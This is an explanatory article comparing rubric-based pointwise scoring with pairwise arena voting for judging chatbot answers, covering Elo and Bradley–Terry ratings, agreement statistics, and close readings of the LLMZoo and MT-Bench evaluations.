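# Rubric scores and arena rankings: two ways of judging chatbot answers

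## Scores, votes and rankings

A chatbot is a program that replies to questions and instructions in ordinary prose, and today's chatbots run on large language models. Some replies are easy to mark, such as the answer to a sum or code that can be tested. Most requests, such as those for a travel plan or a condolence letter, have no single correct answer, so comparing two chatbots depends on somebody's judgement of their replies. Evaluators collect these judgements in two main ways. They ask a judge to score each answer on stated qualities, or they show the judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then compute a ranking from the scores or votes.

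A user asks two chatbots, "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mont Blanc?" One replies "About 84 °C." The other gives the same figure in three paragraphs that also explain air pressure, give a rule of thumb (roughly one degree less for every 300 metres of height) and offer some advice about cooking pasta in the mountains. A judge scores both answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, coherence and detail. The short answer gets 5, 4 and 2. The long one gets 4, 4 and 4, losing a point on relevance because of the cooking advice.

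The judge can also vote for the better answer. A climber with cold hands will probably pick the short one, and a physics student the long one. The six scores show where each answer is strong, but not which one the judge prefers. The vote records only that preference, without the reason, the margin, or whether either answer was any good.

### Two ways of asking

A rubric is a set of written instructions that tells a judge which qualities to look for and what each score means. Each quality is called a dimension. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one answer without seeing a rival answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and decides which is better, often with the option of calling a tie.

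The judge can be a person or a second language model, known as a judge model. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both methods for judge models, with nearly identical prompts. The judge rates a single answer from 1 to 10 under one prompt, and compares two answers and chooses A, B or a tie under the other. Both prompts require a brief explanation and list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, so a pairwise judge can also work from a list of dimensions.

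Pairwise comparison requires many more judgements as the number of models grows. Ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer. But pointwise scores are comparable only if the judges share a scale, and one marker may give a 7 to an answer that another would give a 5. A harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree about which answer is better. An arena collects many pairwise comparisons and turns them into a ranking of models. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, a public website. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks its visitors for votes because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading rubric. Judge models have a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues expect absolute scores to change more than pairwise verdicts when one judge model replaces another.

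When judge models compare two answers, they often favour one because of its position. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and to award a win only if the same answer wins both times. Han and Kim (2026) did this with five recent judge models in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. The judges gave the same verdict in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of comparisons, depending on the model.

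Comparing answers side by side also magnifies small differences. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two answers a judge model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. Across four judge models, about 35% of the pairwise preferences flipped, compared with about 9% when the judges scored the answers separately.

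The evidence does not entirely favor pointwise scoring. In a second test, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2–7% of pairwise comparisons. Equal scores were correct here, but a judge that gives them so often may also give them to answers that differ in quality. Evaluators encounter this problem as score compression, where scores crowd into a narrow part of the scale and models become hard to tell apart.

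### From many scores to one

Rating a model's answers to a hundred questions on three dimensions yields 300 scores. To get a single score for the model, evaluators have to combine these, first across the dimensions and then across the questions.

The simplest way to combine dimensions is to count them equally. The short answer about Mont Blanc then totals 11 and the long one 12, so the long one wins. Suppose instead that relevance counts three times, because the user asked only for a temperature. The short answer now totals 15 + 4 + 2 = 21 and the long one 12 + 4 + 4 = 20, so the short one wins, although the judges' scores are the same. Equal weights are also a choice, and they do not give the dimensions equal influence. If every model gets a 5 for coherence, coherence adds the same amount to every total and cannot affect the ranking. Some evaluators choose their weights deliberately. *LLMEval*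 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave accuracy a larger share of the total than fluency or logic.

A third option is to have the judge give one overall score, as the 1-to-10 prompt of Zheng and colleagues does. This spares the evaluator the awkward choice of weights, but the judge still weights the dimensions implicitly, in a way that nobody can inspect and that may differ from one question to the next. Zheng and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study and suggest separating the dimensions.

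Nearly everyone combines scores across questions by taking the mean, but counting wins can produce a different winner. Suppose one model scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 on four questions, and a rival scores 8 on all of them. The first model gives the better answer on three of the four questions, but its mean is 7 and the rival's is 8. LLMZoo, an open-source chatbot project from 2023, has a measure of each kind. Its performance ratio is one model's average score as a percentage of another's, and its beat rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, with ties left out.

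In *Better than Average*, Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reanalysed 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, image-captioning and dialogue systems, all scored by automatic metrics rather than judges. They combined each set of scores by the mean, by the median and by a method that counts wins. The three methods disagreed on the best system in about 30% of the evaluations.

Peyrard and colleagues favor counting wins, because a few outliers can shift a mean. They argue that trusting the mean over the win count when the two disagree implies that the better system does worse on most of the test. This is persuasive if the score of 1 is a quirk of the metric. It is much less so if the 1 stands for a confidently wrong drug dose, because the evaluator then needs to know how large the failure was, and a win count discards that information. Wins can always be computed from scores, question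 by question, but scores can't be recovered from wins.

### From votes to ratings

Votes also need combining. The obvious method, giving each model its percentage of wins, is misleading because it ignores the strength of the opponents, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains. A model that wins 70% of its comparisons against weak opponents may well be worse than one that wins 55% against strong ones. When a site adds and removes models over time, no two models face quite the same opponents.

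Chess had this problem long before chatbots did, and its solution is the Elo rating. Each player has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected result. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After the vote, A's rating moves towards what happened:

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ scales each rating change. Zhang and colleagues used $K = 32$. If two models are rated 1000, each has an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A model rated 1200 that beats a model rated 1000 gains only about 8, because its expected score was 0.76. If it loses, it drops about 24.

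However, the ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and win one vote each. If A wins first, the ratings go to 1016 and 984. A is now the slight favourite, so it loses more points in the second vote than it gained in the first, and finishes at about 998.5 against B's 1001.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead, even though each has still won once. Zhang and colleagues found that vote order can still change models' rankings with thousands of real votes.

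This suits chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should therefore count for more. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, describe it as both the benefit and the drawback of running scores, which adapt when conditions change but never settle. A fixed version of a language model, however, does not improve with practice, and an arena has every vote on file. For these reasons LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, replaced the running update with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, as it announced in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). LMArena, the company that grew out of the project, still uses that model to compute its leaderboards.

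The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve as Elo:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

What differs is how the ratings come about. Instead of nudging them after each vote, a computer looks at all the votes together and finds the set of ratings under which those votes would have been most probable. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times model $i$ beat model $j$, it maximises

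$$\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij} \, \log P(i \text{ beats } j)$$

This sum depends only on the counts $w_{ij}$, so the order of the votes does not affect the ratings. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. At the best fit, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model against its actual opponents equals the number it had. This is how the method accounts for the strength of those opponents.

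Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change none of them. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with $e$ in place of 10 and without the 400, which gives small ratings around zero. Multiplying these by about 174 converts them to the chess scale.

If one model is rated 1414 and another 1400, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−14/400)), or about 0.52. The higher-rated model should win about 52 comparisons in 100, with ties counted as halves. That difference is real if it holds up, but no user would notice it in a day's use, and it takes about 2,400 direct comparisons before a 95% margin of error around 52% excludes 50%. A lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The erratic model described above, which won three questions out of four, would be rated 191 points higher than the rival with the better average.

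A single number per model also cannot capture every pattern in the votes. Suppose model X scores 9, 7, 5 on three questions, Y scores 7, 5, 9 and Z scores 5, 9, 7. Then X beats Y on two of the three questions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. A Bradley–Terry fit must give all three the same rating. Such cycles seem to be rare in practice. Brocai and Becker (2026) looked for them in the verdicts of six judge models on two collections of texts in *Pair Difficulty Matters* and found almost none. Nearly all the inconsistencies they did find involved ties.

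### How far two judges agree

If a judge model is to stand in for people, somebody has to check it against people, and there are two quite different checks.

Item-level agreement is how often two judges agree about a single answer or pair of answers. Zheng and colleagues define it for votes as the probability that two judges, drawn at random from the groups being compared, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. The figure depends heavily on whether ties are counted, because random guessing produces 33% agreement with three possible verdicts and 50% when ties are excluded.

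Agreement among people is also a misleading benchmark for a judge model. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge model that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement rate is higher than the human rate simply because it sided with the majority.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives it as agreement beyond what chance would produce:

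$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Judges who agree on 60% of items where chance gives 50% have a kappa of 0.2.

Rank correlation measures how similarly two methods order the same models, without comparing their judgements of single items. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models, counts the pairs that both methods put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how far each model's rank differs between the two methods. Both are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, nine of the ten pairs match, so tau is 0.8, and rho is 0.9.

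The two checks can give very different impressions of the same judge. Suppose a person and a judge model each pick model X's answer over model Y's on 60% of questions, independently of each other. They will agree on 52% of the questions (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet over 400 questions both will almost certainly put X ahead, because the noise in individual verdicts averages out.

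Brocai and Becker add a second reason, which is that some disagreements affect the ratings more than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison between two nearly equal models is close to a coin flip, so a "wrong" verdict there hardly shifts the ratings, while a wrong verdict between a strong model and a weak one shifts them a lot. Judges, like people, disagree mostly about the close pairs. For example, when the small judge model Gemma-3-4B was asked which of two school texts is easier to understand, it chose the same text after the order was reversed in only 22% of pairs. Its ranking still correlated with the teachers' ranking at 0.68, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose the same text in 78% of pairs.

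The argument holds only if the errors cancel out or fall on close pairs. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts exactly 60% of the time and differed only in where they went wrong. The more their errors fell on lopsided pairs, the worse their rankings became. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that a judge biased towards one model can also put that model in the wrong place, even if it is right about nearly every other model's answers and so looks excellent item by item.

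Gera and colleagues had 48 judge set-ups score 63 models' answers to 500 requests and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The best reached a tau of 0.83. The judges mostly ranked the models better when they scored answers one at a time than when they compared each answer with a fixed model's answer, which goes somewhat against the common advice to prefer comparisons. Because every comparison used the same fixed model, the study did not test full pairwise comparison.

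Han and Kim took both measurements on the same material, which makes theirs the more direct test. Their five judge models re-judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, each with one human vote. Kappa was low for all five, from 0.05 to 0.30. (The sample contained no human ties, so every tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement.) Han and Kim had predicted in advance that the rankings would hold up anyway, with a median tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67:

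| Judge model | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of models in the wrong order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

So a kappa of 0.27 was enough for a nearly correct ranking, but a kappa of 0.05 was not. More verdicts would probably not have corrected GPT-6 Luna's ranking, because it favoured Anthropic's models far more than the human voters did, and averaging does not remove that kind of bias. On 16 of the 23 pairs with a clear human preference, it did not settle on the human choice at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair.

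A judge can also achieve a high rank correlation without being able to tell similar models apart. If ten models form five well-separated pairs of near-equals, a judge that orders the five pairs perfectly but guesses within each will reach a tau of 0.89 on average. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes the same problem in search-engine evaluation, where adding more systems of varied quality can inflate the correlation. For chatbots, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* reports that automatic rankings get sharply worse when the models are close in quality. People most often need help choosing between such models.

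## LLMZoo: four qualities, one score

LLMZoo appeared in April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT. Its developers, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, wanted an open alternative for people who could not use ChatGPT because of restrictions by OpenAI or their own governments. FreedomIntelligence's *LLM Zoo* (2023) offers training data, code and two families of chatbot, Phoenix and Chimera. The group trained Phoenix on instructions and conversations in more than 40 languages. Chimera had the same training but started from LLaMA, Meta's language model, and works mainly in languages with Latin or Cyrillic script.

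In *Phoenix*, the technical report on both models, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested them with 80 questions from an earlier chatbot project and 20 of their own. They told GPT-4 to judge the answers on four qualities, which were helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 returned one score per answer.

### The test from Vicuna

The 80 questions come from *Vicuna* (2023), the post in which LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, announced its own chatbot, Vicuna-13B. LMSYS had trained it on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and published the code as FastChat, its software for training, running and testing chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the questions, ten in each of eight categories, including role play, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city).

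LMSYS then collected answers from Vicuna and four rivals. For each question it put Vicuna's answer and one rival's answer into a single prompt, and GPT-4 scored both out of 10. Adding up the 80 scores gave these totals (the last column follows from the other two):

| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna as a percentage of rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
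| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality is based on the bottom row. Even so, GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as good or better on the other 45%.

LLaMA, which had no chat training, earned 74% of Vicuna's points even though GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answers on more than 90% of the questions. If a model can lose almost every comparison and still get 74%, then 92% is much further from 100% than it looks. LMSYS qualified the claim, calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warning that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and maths.

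The table also shows that these scores were not pointwise, because Vicuna's total depended on which model it was paired with. Its answers earned 704 points (8.8 per answer) next to Alpaca's but only 638 (8.0 per answer) next to ChatGPT's. GPT-4 was apparently marking each answer partly by comparison with the other. Dividing the 704 from the Alpaca match by ChatGPT's 693 would put Vicuna's quality at 102% of ChatGPT's.

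### Two prompts and two judges

Chen and colleagues added two categories, reasoning and grammar, which brought the test to 100 questions in ten categories. They asked the questions in Chinese, English and several other languages.

LLMZoo reused LMSYS's prompt for the performance ratio. GPT-4 saw the question and both answers, then wrote a line containing only two scores from 1 to 10, followed by an explanation. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, GPT-4 gave the scores before writing any reasons. If Phoenix averages 7.5 over the 100 questions and its rival averages 8, the ratio is 7.5/8, or about 94%.

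The LLMZoo team had a quota on their OpenAI account, so they used GPT-4 only for Chinese and English. For the other languages they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and less reliable judge that tended to give both answers high scores. This score compression makes the weaker model look better than it is, because two scores of 9 give a ratio of 100% however different the answers are.

They therefore stopped asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for scores and asked it which answer was better. The second prompt lists the same four qualities but asks for the reasoning before the verdict. The judge describes how each answer does on each quality, compares the two overall, and gives its verdict in the last line, with ">" for better and "=" for equal. The beat rate is the share of wins among these verdicts, leaving out ties. If Phoenix wins 40 questions, loses 50 and ties 10, its beat rate is 40/90, or 44%. Chen and colleagues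 also computed beat rates for Chinese and English, so those two languages have both measures.

The report includes one sample judgement from each judge, on answers to a question about how language and cultural barriers affect relationships in a multicultural society. GPT-4 judged the Chinese version and gave Phoenix's answer 8 and the answer from BELLE, an open-source Chinese model, 7. It praised Phoenix's answer for its advice and its concrete examples, such as humour and etiquette, and found BELLE's abstract. It then said Phoenix was better on all four qualities, although it had not commented on accuracy.

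GPT-3.5 Turbo read an English version with a different pair of answers. It gave both answers almost the same praise on each of the four qualities, then picked the second as more comprehensive, although the first was longer and listed five separate problems. Two samples are weak evidence about hundreds of verdicts. But if they are typical, the judges formed a general impression and used the four qualities more as a reminder of what a good answer is like than as a rubric.

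Neither prompt defines the qualities, assigns them weights, or explains how a 6 differs from an 8.

### Five matches in Chinese

Volunteers also compared Phoenix's Chinese answers with those of five other models, without knowing which model had written which answer, and could call a tie. ChatGPT and Baidu's Wenxin were commercial products, ChatGLM-6b had public weights but undisclosed training data, and BELLE and Chinese-Alpaca were fully open. The table lists Phoenix's results against each model. The last two columns each turn the votes into a percentage. The first leaves out ties, as the beat rate is supposed to do, and the second counts each tie as half a win.

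| Rival | Performance ratio (GPT-4) | Beat rate (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Human wins–ties–losses | Human win rate, no ties | Human win rate, ties as halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.2% | 35.75% | 12–35–53 | 18.5% | 29.5% |
| ChatGLM-6b | 94.6% | 36.0% | 36–11–53 | 40.4% | 41.5% |
| Wenxin | 96.8% | 44.0% | 29–25–46 | 38.7% | 41.5% |
| BELLE-7b-2m | 122.7% | 65.25% | 55–31–14 | 79.7% | 70.5% |
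| Chinese-Alpaca-13b | 125.2% | 74.5% | 56–31–13 | 81.2% | 71.5% |

By all three measures, Phoenix lost to ChatGPT, ChatGLM and Wenxin, and beat BELLE and Chinese-Alpaca. The ratio and the beat rate also put the five rivals in the same order, although the judges were different. FreedomIntelligence concludes on the project's page that the human votes show the same trend as the automatic evaluation, and this is right about the winners.

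The human voters reverse one pair in the judge models' ranking. With ties left out, Phoenix did slightly worse against Wenxin than against ChatGLM, while both judge models rated ChatGLM the tougher opponent. The swap lowers Kendall's tau to 0.8, but it matters little. The human rates differ by less than two points and rest on 75 and 89 decisive votes, and with so few votes, chance alone often produces differences of seven or eight points. If ties count as halves, the two rivals are exactly level.

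Phoenix's beat rate is almost the same against ChatGPT (35.75%) as against ChatGLM (36%). Human voters separated the two much more clearly. When they had a preference, they chose Phoenix over ChatGPT 18.5% of the time and over ChatGLM 40.4% of the time. On the chess scale of the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of 18.5% puts ChatGPT about 258 points ahead of Phoenix, while a rate of 35.75% puts it only about 102 points ahead.

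GPT-3.5 Turbo made ChatGPT look too weak, even though it was in effect judging its own answers. Favouring its own answers would have made ChatGPT look too strong. Guessing on some questions is a better explanation, because it pulls every rate towards 50%. With ties left out, four of the five beat rates, all except ChatGLM's, are closer to 50% than the human rates are.

However, part of the gap may come from the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues state that the beat rate is wins divided by wins plus losses, leaving out ties, but no whole numbers of wins and losses on 100 questions give 35.75%. All ten of their beat rates against rivals in Chinese and English are multiples of 0.25, which would be very unlikely if the number of ties varied from match to match. Two rounds of 100 verdicts with ties counted as halves would produce such figures, and so would an average over four rounds without ties.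 Chen and colleagues do not explain the figures.

If the beat rate did count ties as halves, the last column is the fair comparison, and the human figure for ChatGPT rises from 18.5% to 29.5% because that match had 35 ties. This is much closer to 35.75%, and the remaining gap of about six points could be chance on 100 questions. The conclusion that human voters favoured ChatGPT far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did therefore holds under the published definition of the beat rate, but is doubtful under the definition that fits the published numbers.

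The performance ratio treats leads and deficits unequally. Excluding ties, human voters preferred ChatGPT to Phoenix 81.5% of the time and Phoenix to Chinese-Alpaca-13b 81.2% of the time, which is nearly the same margin. But GPT-4 scored Phoenix 25% higher than Chinese-Alpaca, and ChatGPT only 17% higher than Phoenix (100 divided by 85.2). One likely reason is that scores stop at 10. If Phoenix averaged 8, a rival would need a 10 on every question to score 25% higher, whereas a weak model could score far below 8.

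The human votes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Each match has one verdict per question, and the report does not say how many volunteers there were or how often they agreed. It also compares only the totals, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4 and the volunteers preferred Phoenix on the same questions. The five rivals were also easy to sort, since three were clearly stronger than the other two.

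### A ratio of 121 and a beat rate of 53

The two measures are harder to reconcile in English:

| Rival of Phoenix | Performance ratio (GPT-4) | Beat rate (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.1% | 43.75% |
| Vicuna-13b | 90.9% | 46.0% |
| ChatGLM-6b | 121.1% | 54.5% |
| Vicuna-7b | 121.2% | 53.0% |

Phoenix's average score was a fifth higher than that of Vicuna-7b, the smaller Vicuna model, yet Phoenix won only slightly more than half of the decisive comparisons. One possible cause is that the average depends on how large each win is, while the beat rate only counts wins. Suppose Phoenix scored 8 on all 100 questions, while Vicuna-7b scored 9 on 47 of them, 7 on 31 and 1 on 22. Vicuna-7b would then average 6.62, which gives a ratio of 121% and a beat rate of 53%. This matches the results, but it assumes that Vicuna-7b failed outright on more than a fifth of the test.

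A batch of empty or broken answers may have lowered Vicuna-7b's score, which looks oddly low. If Phoenix had 87.1% of ChatGPT's average and 121.2% of Vicuna-7b's, then Vicuna-7b had about 72% of ChatGPT's. The same calculation gives Vicuna-13b 96%, close to LMSYS's 92%. The smallest Chimera model, which started from LLaMA-7b and learned from the same kind of conversations, as Vicuna-7b did, reached 85.2% of ChatGPT's score on LMSYS's 80 questions. These estimates from ratios are rough, though, because each model's average depends on which rival's answer is in the same prompt.

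The other possible cause is the judge. All four English beat rates fall between 43.75% and 54.5%, which is what a judge that often guesses would produce. LMSYS's results also suggest this explanation. GPT-4 supplied both the scores and the wins there, and a score ratio of 121% over Alpaca came with wins on more than 90% of the questions, compared with 53% in LLMZoo. Different models can produce different patterns of scores, but this difference is very large.

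Still, GPT-3.5 Turbo can't have been choosing at random all the time. It gave Phoenix a beat rate of 97% against the multilingual model Guanaco in Arabic, and only 7.75% against its own answers in Korean, so it could evidently detect a large difference in quality. Perhaps both causes were at work in English, where most answers were close enough that random choices decided many of the questions, while a minority of bad answers produced the gap in GPT-4's averages.

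The prompts differed too, since one judge gave its verdict before its reasons and the other after them. Because the judge, the prompt and the formula all changed at once, the published figures can't show which caused the difference. GPT-4 had already scored both answers to every question, so Chen and colleagues could have counted how often Phoenix scored higher, but they report no such count. A figure near 53% would have meant that the averages caused the difference, and one near 90% that GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

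Chimera's headline result needs similar caution. Chen and colleagues write that its largest version reached 96.6% of ChatGPT's quality, a record for an open-source model. They based this figure on only LMSYS's 80 questions, to reproduce LMSYS's settings exactly. Chimera scored far higher than Phoenix in English by this ratio, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts on English answers, its beat rate against ChatGPT was 42.25%, slightly below Phoenix's 43.75%.

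Human votes could have decided between them, but the volunteers judged only Chinese answers. Directly after reporting the 96.6%, Chen and colleagues write that "the evaluation is not rigorous enough" and promise human evaluations in a revision. They repeat the warning among the report's limitations. The project's page shows the 96.6% in bold type but omits the warning.

For the other languages, Chen and colleagues report only the beat rate. They call Chimera slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in French and Spanish, where its beat rates are 54.1% and 52.7%. But with about 100 questions, a model exactly as good as its rival will often finish that far above 50% by luck.

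### Prompts for separate qualities

The project's page advertises a "multidimensional comparison", but its tables contain only overall ratios and votes. Neither the page nor the technical report includes a prompt for scoring relevance, coherence or detail separately. However, a later project obtained separate verdicts from LLMZoo's evaluation.

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to make chatbots faster with *Skeleton-of-Thought*, a method in which a model writes a short outline of its answer and then expands all the points at the same time. To check whether this harmed the answers, they had GPT-4 compare them with the same model's ordinary answers, for 12 models and the 80 Vicuna questions. They describe LLMZoo's evaluation as one general measure and five detailed ones (coherence, diversity, immersion, integrity and relevance), each of which is a pairwise preference rather than a score.

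Of the five names, only "immersion" and "integrity" are unclear, at least for an answer about tax or time management. Without the wording of the prompts, it is hard to know what GPT-4 was choosing between.

The separate verdicts showed a trade-off that a single overall verdict would have hidden. On average, the outline method improved diversity and relevance but hurt coherence and immersion. Ning and colleagues attribute the gains to the outline, which makes a model cover several aspects of a question and leave out filler. A loss of coherence is also to be expected, because the model writes each point in parallel with the others, without seeing how they turn out. A user who wants a checklist may accept that loss, but one who wants an essay probably won't.

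The same experiment shows how much an overall verdict can depend on the prompt. GPT-4 rated the outline method's answer better in 45.8% of cases with LLMZoo's general prompt, but in only 29.5% with FastChat's. Ning and colleagues left coding and maths questions, on which the method does badly, out of the LLMZoo results, but that explains only part of the gap. Those are an eighth of the questions, so even if the method had won none of them, leaving them out would raise the FastChat figure only to about 34%. With both prompts, the same models gained most from the method, and it suited the same categories of question.

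Other researchers rewrote the Vicuna prompt. *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (September 2023) comes closest to a proper rubric. It still puts two assistants' answers in one prompt, but has GPT-4 score each answer from 0 to 3 separately on coherence, relevance, factual consistency and accuracy. It also briefly defines these qualities. A coherent answer "should be well-structured and well-organized", and a relevant one should be relevant to the question and the context. The second definition is nearly circular, but the separate scores let a reader see where an answer lost points.

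Level of detail caused the most trouble of LLMZoo's four qualities, because a judge that looks for detail tends to reward length. Although level of detail receives no score of its own, it can affect the overall score a good deal. *Natural Language Embedded Programs for Hybrid Language Symbolic Reasoning* (2023) therefore uses two versions of the Vicuna prompt, one that lists level of detail and one that does not, and notes that the first favours GPT-4's long answers.

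Adapted versions of the prompt were still in use in January 2026. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score two answers from 1 to 10, in steps of 0.25, based on correctness, fluency and level of detail. Its prompt adds instructions not to give both answers the same score or prefer the longer one. The paper uses the scores only to decide which answer won.

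## FastChat: MT-Bench grades and Chatbot Arena votes

Within a few months, the FastChat developers at LMSYS replaced the Vicuna test with two others, which Zheng and colleagues describe in a single paper. MT-Bench is a fixed set of 80 questions, and a judge model scores or compares the answers. In Chatbot Arena, which opened in May 2023 and is now called Arena, visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed chatbots, and vote.

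### Eighty questions, each with a follow-up

People, not GPT-4, wrote MT-Bench's questions and tried to make them hard enough to separate good chatbots from mediocre ones. The benchmark has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, role play, extracting information from a text, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities.

Each MT-Bench question has two turns. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then asks the chatbot to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A maths question defines f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for a value of x at which f(x) is 0. Since f(2) is 0, a chatbot that gets the first turn right can answer the second with x = 2.

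In pointwise scoring, the judge model reads one chatbot's conversation and a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. For each turn, it writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. The chatbot's MT-Bench score is the mean of all 160 ratings. The judge doesn't score the six qualities separately, and the prompt doesn't define them or describe what a 6 or an 8 looks like, so it is hardly more of a rubric than LLMZoo's. Unlike the Vicuna prompt, it asks for an explanation before the rating.

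GPT-4 needed a different prompt to judge maths answers. In one question a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when the researchers asked it directly. As a judge, it endorsed a chatbot's answer of $295 and gave faulty arithmetic to support it. On ten maths questions, each judged with the chatbots' answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to 6, although it often copied a chatbot's mistake into its own solution. The best remedy, which left 3 failures, was to have GPT-4 answer the question before it saw the chatbots' answers and then show it that answer as a reference.

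MT-Bench spreads models out much more than the Vicuna test did. GPT-4 scored 8.99, GPT-3.5 7.94, Vicuna-13B 6.39, Alpaca-13B 4.53 and LLaMA-13B 2.61. LLaMA-13B had earned 74% of Vicuna's points in the old test and now earned 41%. Vicuna earned 80% of GPT-3.5's score, whereas the original announcement had put it at 92% of ChatGPT's quality. Its share was lower even though LMSYS had since retrained it on more conversations. Harder questions probably explain part of the change, and scoring each answer alone may explain some of the rest.

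The score reflects style as well as knowledge. Zheng and colleagues trained one version of Vicuna-7B on only 3,000 selected conversations and another on the full collection. The first scored 5.95 on MT-Bench and the second 6.00. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, they scored 37.3 and 47.1, while LLaMA-7B, the base model, scored 35.2. Training on the smaller set taught the model to answer in a style that GPT-4 graded well, but added little to its knowledge.

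### What the 80% covers

Zheng and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against two sets of human votes. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models and cast about 3,000 votes. For Chatbot Arena, the researchers drew 3,000 votes at random from the roughly 30,000 that visitors cast in the site's first month.

GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers by pairwise comparison and by pointwise scoring. A pairwise verdict that changed when the answers swapped places counted as a tie. In pointwise scoring, the answer with the higher rating won. The table gives item-level agreement, with the number of votes in brackets. The MT-Bench rows are for the first turn, and the second-turn figures differ by at most four points.

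| Who is compared with whom | Agreement with ties (chance 33%) | Agreement without ties (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | | |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and an expert | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and an expert | 60% (1,280) | 85% (739) |
| Two experts | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| **Chatbot Arena** | | |
| GPT-4 comparing pairs, and a visitor | 64% (3,066) | 87% (1,944) |
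| GPT-4 scoring single answers, and a visitor | 60% (2,968) | 85% (1,761) |
| GPT-3.5 comparing pairs, and a visitor | 54% (3,061) | 83% (1,567) |
| Claude-v1 comparing pairs, and a visitor | 53% (3,062) | 84% (1,475) |

The paper's headline result, that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time and as often as people agree with each other, comes from the last column. That column excludes every comparison that either judge called a tie, including those where GPT-4's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. For GPT-4's pairwise verdicts, this removes 36% of the MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of the arena comparisons.

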